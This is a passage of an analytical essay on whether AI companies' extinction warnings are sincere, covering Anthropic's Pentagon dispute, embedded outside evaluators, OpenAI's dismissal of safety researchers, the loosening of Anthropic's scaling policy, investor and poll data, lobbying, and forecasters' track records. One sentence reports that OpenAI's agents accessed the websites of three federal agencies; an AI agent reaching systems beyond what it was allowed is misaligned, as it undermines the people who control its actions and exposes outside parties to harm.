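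OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus. Michael Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer who used to work at Goldman Sachs, reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that OpenAI had also filed confidentially by June, but that people now expect it to sell shares in 2027. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders cannot compare what it tells investors with what Altman has said about the end of humanity.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

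The clearest case of a company putting a principle ahead of its business began in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries.

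Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August, as Nolan reports, a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned investors that the fight could seriously harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

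The military contract was worth at most $200 million, which was small for a company of Anthropic's size, and the refusal may have impressed some customers and staff. A company that only wanted to look principled might have refused at first, but it would have had a strong reason to give in once the government threatened the rest of its business, especially as OpenAI had signed a contract of its own. Anthropic was still fighting eight months later, when it filed its prospectus. That is strong evidence that its leaders will accept a large and uncertain cost to keep a promise.

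The promise, however, concerned surveillance and weapons, and many civil-liberties groups object to both without believing that a superintelligence might kill everyone. The dispute is evidence of Amodei's character, which makes his other statements more credible, but it doesn't directly test his belief about extinction.

Restricted releases are weaker evidence that the companies believe the warnings. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking skills, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos. Each company gave up sales while the limits lasted. But a serious attack carried out with its model could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, so even a company that didn't fear superintelligence had good reason to limit access.

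Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) partly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that means giving something up, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances left it no choice.

### Outside evaluators

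Anthropic kept the only unconditional promise in Amodei's September essay. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six people from METR now had access like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

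The comparison with bank examiners makes METR's access sound more secure than it is, because the law lets examiners into a bank whether or not the bank agrees, while METR needs Anthropic's permission. Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal. They removed most of the best evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress.

In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

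A company's willingness to let in outside evaluators is better evidence that it isn't exaggerating its progress than that it fears extinction. A company that was inventing its progress would be foolish to let METR examine its data. METR's staff were already inside Anthropic in August, before Coxon's resignation drew wide attention to the subject, and they broadly confirmed that its progress had sped up. This is good evidence that Anthropic is not making up the acceleration. But a company that thought extinction impossible might still invite evaluators in, because they reassure customers and regulators.

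Responsible practices may help with hiring too. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". If he is right, companies recover some of what they spend on responsible practices. That is good for safety, but it makes the practices weaker evidence of sincerity.

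### The dismissals at OpenAI

Five weeks before OpenAI announced its agreement with METR, it fired three of its safety researchers in a dispute involving METR. On 9 October it said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

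The three researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Any company may dismiss people who pass on its secrets, and one that feared dangerous AI would have an extra reason to guard those secrets. It would also need staff who felt free to report bad news. If OpenAI's account is true, the dismissals are almost no evidence of what its leaders believe. If the researchers' account is true, OpenAI punished people for helping outside oversight work. That would be a poor way to treat a danger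 its leaders took seriously, although people sometimes silence critics whose fears they share.

### Promises that became weaker

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required safeguards to be ready before the company trained or released more capable models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a history of the policy, recounts that employees told one critic more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. But the policy only implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were late, and from the start it included a clause that let the company revise its commitments if other developers did not match them.

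Anthropic then loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.0, in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and within a week SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 TIME reported that version 3.0 had dropped the policy's central promise not to train a more capable model unless Anthropic could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors raced ahead. Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon became public the same month.

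*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic was worth more at each step than at the one before. This is the weaker criticism, because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that the same is true of almost everything it did in those years. The stronger one is that a promise is evidence of belief only if the company keeps it when that requires a real sacrifice. Anthropic got credit for this promise while it required little sacrifice, then withdrew it as the models approached the point where it might have required a lot. Kaplan's explanation is the race argument again, which a company could make whether or not it was sincere.

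Some people who think the danger is real are unimpressed by that argument. Soares says he doesn't know whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors. But he is sure that anyone who tries has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice, but considers its safety culture inadequate for the problem.

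*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) tries to infer Anthropic's plan from its behaviour. In this account, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause and use up its lead on alignment research, before finishing the intelligence explosion and gambling on a "pivotal act", usually a drastic step to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed, partly because the lead is likely to be less than a month. If Anthropic does have such a plan, its speed so far isn't evidence that it disbelieves its warnings, because the pause comes later. But a company that never intended to pause would look the same until then.

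An earlier test may be possible. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards voluntarily following his proposed rules, including the speed limits on self-improvement, and hoped to formalise them over time. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. An insincere company would have little reason to give up a month of progress while its competitors kept going. If Anthropic did so and METR confirmed it, that would be much better evidence that the company believes in the danger than anything in the prospectus.

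## Whether the warnings bring in money, customers or favourable rules

People can test whether the warnings work as marketing without knowing anyone's motives, because the claim is about effects. If they do work, investors, customers or lawmakers should behave differently after hearing one. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have run good experiments on attention, but too many other events affected share prices in the autumn of 2026 to learn much from them about the warnings.

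### Investors

Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies in September, so neither had a share price that could respond to Coxon's thread or Amodei's essay. Shares in other AI companies moved in both directions on Monday 14 September, the first trading day after the essay. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that Nvidia fell more than 3% in the morning, and that Intel, AMD and Marvell fell between 5% and 6%. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%. The Nasdaq fell 1% that day, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

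Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell chips far more than those that buy them. Microsoft and Google could stop building data centres and collect the profits from the ones they have. If Luria is right, investors were reacting to the chance that AI companies would spend less. If the essay had mainly convinced them that AI was more powerful than they had thought, chipmakers should have gained too, since powerful AI needs a lot of chips.

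This is only weak evidence against the idea that warnings attract investors. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds had touched 5%, and traders increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. Any of these could have pushed technology shares down.

Looking at a longer period doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on the end date. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October, four weeks after Coxon resigned. *Doesn't answer the big questions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it lost more than 11%, or roughly $8 trillion, over the next six weeks. A critic could cite the record as evidence that warnings bring in money, and an AI company could cite the later fall as evidence against it. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026) links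 the October losses to interest rates and the cost of developing AI. In November Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, and when he returned 11 days later the index rose about 5% in a day.

Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The gain is not in itself a sign of exceptional demand, because American companies' shares have risen by an average of nearly a fifth on their first day since 1980.

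The valuation is ambiguous too. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reports less than the $1.5 trillion that other outlets gave at the lower offer price, presumably because they counted different shares, such as those employees can buy later. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, notes that people had originally expected $2 trillion. The company had also reached most of its value by May, before the September warnings but after Amodei's earlier ones.

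#### A better test

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share's movement came from a particular kind of news. For these warnings, the steps would be:

1. List the warnings by a fixed rule before looking at any prices. The rule might include every public statement in which someone at a frontier company gives a date or a probability for a catastrophe.
2. Use ordinary days to estimate how each share moves with the market. The usual formula is R = α + βM, where R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and α and β are constants for that share.
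3. On the day of each warning, subtract the return that the formula predicts from the actual one. The difference is the "abnormal return".
4. Average the abnormal returns over all the warnings, and compare the result with how much they vary on ordinary days.

Suppose a chipmaker has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, so its shares usually move one and a half times as much as the market. If the market falls 1% and the shares fall 3%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. If abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%, a single return of −1.5% could easily be due to chance. But if the average over 16 separate warnings were also −1.5%, its standard error would be 2% ÷ √16, or 0.5%, and chance would be unlikely to explain it.

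AI companies now make up so much of the S&P 500 that subtracting the index's movement would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that ten companies make up 40% of the index and that eight of them are technology companies. Researchers should instead use companies that have little to do with AI as the comparison.

Researchers would find it harder to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of demonstrations of what AI can do. Coxon posted his thread on the day that OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so a price change that day could be a response to either. Researchers would also have to separate warnings of danger from calls to slow down, because a slowdown affects profits directly. Anthropic's shares are now a more direct measure, but they have not been trading for long.

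### Customers and the public

Americans are using AI more even as their opinion of it worsens. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although the question had changed somewhat. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share using AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51% in a year. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively* reports that nearly four in ten Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

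Use of AI and worry about it have risen together. We would expect this if fear attracted customers, but also if AI became more useful while people worried about their jobs. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people and are also more likely to expect it to harm society. We can't tell from the surveys whether worry led anyone to use AI or whether using it made them worry.

These polls also provide little evidence about Anthropic's customers. Only 6% of adults in Pew's survey used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, so a warning could impress the people who buy software for a bank without affecting a national poll.

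#### Before and after September

In February, before Coxon's resignation, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults soon after the resignation, between 24 and 28 September, and 64% said much the same, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| | Pew, February | AP-NORC, September |
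|---|---|---|
| Too quickly | 63% | 64% |
| About the right pace | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | not reported |

The polls are good evidence that most Americans were uneasy about the pace of AI before September, but they can't measure how much the most prominent warnings in years added to that unease. The warnings seem to have changed almost nobody's mind, but the two polls are hard to compare. Some people told Pew in February that they were unsure, whereas the September figures for the three answers add up to 99%, so nearly everyone chose one of them. Without the unsure people, the share answering "too quickly" in February was 75%, which would mean that concern fell. Unsure people may tend to pick the middle answer when they have to choose, which could explain the apparent fall.

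There is also little sign that the warnings have earned the industry trust. About six in ten people told Pew they weren't confident in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trust businesses to use it responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. A better question would be whether people trust Anthropic more than OpenAI and would pay more for its products as a result.

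Fear seems to go along with support for regulation. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), a poll published ten days after Coxon resigned, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A year earlier, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such rules.

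Professional campaigners have found extinction a difficult message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they talk about extinction. This suggests that warnings of doom have less power over the public than supposed, though it doesn't refute Serazio's theory, since a warning that fails to make people protest might still make them curious about the product.

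### Experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments in 2024 for their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800. Hoes and Gilardi recorded their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

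Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

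If talk of extinction distracts people from present harm, the group that read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower. These are the main results for that group:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
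| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because testing many hypotheses makes a fluke more likely. Only the drop of 0.42 in how much people thought immediate harms would matter fits the distraction theory. Its p-value was just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the drop did not appear again in the larger third experiment, which was partly meant to replicate the first two. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

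This is the best evidence on whether individuals are distracted, and it counts against the theory. Its main weakness is that participants read five headlines once, in early or mid-2024, and answered questions immediately. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. A replication by another team, using coverage of the September 2026 warnings, would be useful.

The experiments also can't show whether the warnings distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this distinction and leaves open how talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could find out by comparing the staff and money agencies assign to each kind of harm before and after the warnings. In September's AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers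 as to keep AI under human control, so public opinion did not require choosing one over the other.

#### Does danger make AI look capable?

The same experiments support the first half of Serazio's argument. People who read about existential risk rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain on a ten-point scale, at 0.31 points with an adjusted p-value of 0.25. But the question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so some people may have rated whether AI would cause it rather than whether it could.

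Serazio's argument also depends on people concluding that a more dangerous AI is better at office work, and then buying it. None of the 19 outcomes Hoes and Gilardi measured across the three experiments was whether people wanted to use or buy AI. In the second experiment, they did ask participants how powerful they thought AI was and how they felt about it. Their short article concentrates on distraction, but the data are public, so anyone could check whether warnings made AI seem both more powerful and less likeable.

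An experiment could test directly whether warnings help sell AI. It would randomly show corporate software buyers one of three things: a warning from an AI researcher, an equally impressive report of what AI can do that doesn't mention danger, or nothing. The buyers would then decide how much of a real budget to spend on AI. If the warning and the report raised spending equally, mentioning danger would have added no sales. If the warning raised it more, Serazio would be right, and AI companies would have a reason to mention catastrophe in their advertising.

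### Which rules the companies wanted

Altman seemed to be seeking regulatory capture in May 2023, when he told Congress that an agency should license powerful AI models. Licensing is a classic way to keep out newcomers, though he wanted to exempt less capable models. OpenAI later behaved quite differently.

Three proposals give a clearer record than general statements of support:

| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
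|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for amendments, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Newsom signed it |
| Ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | Opposed it | Had asked the White House for federal rules that override state ones | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

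SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 is milder. It requires developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

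Both bills would therefore have imposed direct costs on frontier companies, including Anthropic, and not on the start-ups that Andrew Ng worries about. Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, which would be surprising if it had been designed to protect large companies from small ones.

Anthropic could still have gained from the two bills. SB 1047 would have left developers responsible for some versions of their models that other people had modified, which would have been a bigger burden for a company with open models, such as Meta. SB 53 required much that Anthropic already did, so the company had to change little to support it. But OpenAI also kept its best models private and had published a safety framework, and it supported neither bill, so these advantages alone may not explain Anthropic's position.

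### Lobbying and elections

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million lobbying the federal government in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though its lobbying covered much more than AI. These totals don't show what each company asked for, and donations to election campaigns are more informative.

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who want light AI regulation and one national standard instead of separate state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

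So leaders of two companies that warn about extinction funded opposite sides in the same elections, and the side that wanted fewer rules had much more money. Brockman has warned about AI since at least his 2018 email to Musk. A critic might say that he and Anthropic each backed the rules that suited them, but this differs from Ng's theory that companies spread fear because they want regulation.

### What they got in September

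In mid-September, when the warnings were at their loudest, President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, asked the companies to regulate themselves and described fears about AI as a Chinese psychological operation. Mark Zuckerberg rejected a collective slowdown. The White House lunch then produced an accord with no legal force.

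Trump's advisers on AI included Huang and Sacks (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, 2026). Huang sells chips to nearly every company in the AI race, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. If any companies captured federal policy that month, they were the ones that did not want to be regulated, and they did it by dismissing the warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic also escaped binding rules, but Amodei had been asking for such rules.

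Some lawmakers did respond, and ABC News reports that 23 states urged Congress to regulate AI. The New Indian Express attributes the pressure in Washington partly to voters' fears about jobs and partly to the attack on Hugging Face and later incidents. OpenAI admitted in late September that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, and it cancelled the release of its latest model the day before the lunch. Lawmakers who reacted to these events may not have been reacting to talk of extinction.

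Capture predicts this pattern no better than sincere concern does. Anthropic's positions fit both theories, because a company could have supported SB 53 either out of fear of AI or to burden its competitors. OpenAI's positions fit neither very well. It warned of catastrophe but resisted the strongest bill about it, perhaps because it really did prefer federal rules. The simplest explanation for the positions of OpenAI, Google and Meta is that companies usually dislike regulation, whether or not they fear their own products.

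A better test of Anthropic would be a rule that burdens it more than its competitors. Amodei's proposed speed limits on self-improvement come close, since Anthropic may be among the first to reach them, but they would also preserve any lead it has. Supporting limits on new data centres would be harder for Anthropic, because it has already committed so much money to computing power. It may soon have to decide whether to do so, since Tangermann reports that lawmakers who campaigned against data centres will take control of Congress early in 2027.

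## How to weigh forecasts and warnings from people with a stake

Readers can check a dated forecast against what happened, even though they can't observe an executive's motives. People who run AI companies have often named dates that were too early. Outside experts and professional forecasters have more often underestimated progress, especially in mathematics and coding. Trusting only people with no money in AI is therefore not enough to correct for bias.

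### The record of company leaders

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium Prize problem, and that it would take a year to a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes. That June, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on expert forecasts, records both remarks. OpenAI, not DeepMind, published its solution to the problem 20 months after Hassabis spoke, two months past the end of his range. His forecast was still much closer than that of the Clay president, who had no AI to sell.

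Other leaders' forecasts were less accurate. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but it did not. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, the figure at Anthropic was a little over 80%. He was right about the direction, and most people would have thought even fourteen months absurdly soon, but his deadline would have badly misled anyone who planned around it.

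Several of the boldest forecasts are still open:

| Who | When | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 |
| Legg | Before 2010 | Even odds of human-level AI | 2028 |
| Altman | January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during Trump's second term | January 2029 |
| Hassabis | August 2025 | Something like AGI in five to ten years, possibly nearer five | 2030 to 2035 |

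Two of them have since become bolder. By October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. In November Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. Their predicted dates have stayed the same or moved earlier, although people who forecast AGI have a reputation for pushing their dates back as they approach.

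Investors who publish forecasts have a stake too. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who left OpenAI and later started an investment fund, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) treats that prediction as unresolved and finds that AI companies' revenue was well below the $100 billion a year he had outlined.

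### How "AI 2027" is doing

*AI 2027* has been graded in more detail than any other AI forecast, although by its own authors. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the forecasters dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the second.

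The results depend heavily on the scoring method. In February, averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories they fell into would have raised the score from about 65% to 75%. Progress on the length of coding tasks was 66% of the predicted pace when compared with the graph the group first published, which contained an error, and 104% when compared with a corrected one.

Some of the scenario's predictions were clearly wrong under any scoring method. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at two months or less. The scenario also had the Chinese government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the forecasters have seen no sign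 of this.

More of the scenario's predictions are for the end of 2026. In it, the leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $67 billion a year, but investors value the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. The scenario also had AI speeding up AI software research by a factor of 1.9, close to the 1.7 that the forecasters now infer from METR's assessment. Its forecast for task length looks too fast. In one central version, AI could complete coding tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% success by the end of the year, but Naam calculates that the forecasters' methods put the figure at only about 27 hours in September.

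If events unfold at three-quarters of the speed a scenario predicted, it is a remarkably good forecast by the standards of the field. But nearly everything in the scenario that people can grade so far concerns the period before AI takes over AI research. Its most important claims, about superintelligence and what it would do, concern a later period and depend on a feedback loop that nobody had observed when the scenario was written.

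### Outside experts and professional forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict things, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in the relevant fields and "superforecasters", people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known. These are the chances that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

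| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Someone who gives an event a 10% chance isn't wrong merely because it happens, since one in ten such events should. It is harder to excuse the superforecasters for giving low chances to four outcomes that all happened. But faster progress in language models lay behind all four, so the superforecasters' misses were closer to one large mistake than four. If the tests had been independent, their forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen.

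The participants overestimated progress in some technologies, so experts don't always underestimate change. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost far less in 2024 than it did, and they expected machines to capture much more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk, including extinction. A good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead is a reason to trust someone's later benchmark forecasts, but so far it is little help in deciding whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

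Experts have continued to underestimate how fast AI improves. In late 2025 the same institute asked its panel how well AI would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 of 15 problems, so the result was less dramatic than it sounds, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

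In mid-2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Those who gave low numbers often argued that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or that current AI recombines known techniques and cannot invent concepts. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a page where anyone can post forecasts, 17 people had a median date of December 2035. That question also requires the AI to work independently and a mathematics journal to publish the proof, so strictly it has not been answered yet.

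People who expect rapid progress did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who found it through a newsletter or social media. Half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. For the end of 2025, they forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the result was 82%, and slightly overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified.

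Their largest errors were about revenue and public opinion rather than test results. Although they were enthusiasts, they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined revenue of only $16 billion a year, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real figure. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

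LeCun and Marcus have repeatedly been surprised by what language models learned to do, so the sceptics' record resembles the experts' more than the executives'. This all suggests that different claims need different corrections. AI executives' dates for broad abilities, such as being "better than almost all humans", have tended to be too early, while outsiders have tended to be wrong when they said AI would not pass a particular test for many years.

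### What surveys of experts can tell us

The newest large survey comes from the institute's standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the panel, known as LEAP, as a way to track the beliefs of experts, superforecasters and the public each month. LEAP began with about 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. Of these, 277 (roughly 82%) answered the second wave. That rate is high, but the institute chose whom to invite, and those who joined had already agreed to take part.

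Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AGI would exist (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters said 2047.

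Headlines tend to omit the condition attached to a forecast. If there is an 80% chance that AGI comes this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. A forecaster with these estimates would put the date by which AGI is as likely as not nearer 2057. Multiplying medians from different people like this is rough, but it shows how far the panel's forecast is from Amodei's. The panel's forecast is also far from that of attendees at a "Summit on Existential Security" in February 2026, whose median date for AGI was 2033.

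The 2050 forecast is out of date, because the survey closed four months before AI solved Navier–Stokes. Even then, the panel seemed to be underestimating progress. Its experts expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success on METR's measure, but METR published a figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still running.

In the survey's first three waves, the industry experts, about a quarter of whom worked for leading AI companies or Nvidia, gave much the same forecasts as the economists and the policy researchers. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. Working in the industry does not seem to bias forecasters much, at least in an anonymous survey. This may not hold for people who run companies and are quoted by name.

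#### How wording changes the answer

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed about 20,000 people who had published at leading conferences, and 2,778 of them, roughly one in seven, responded. On average, they gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. When the group asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. The questions differ, but it is hard to see what could justify a 69-year gap. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also varied with how the question was asked, from 38% to 51%.

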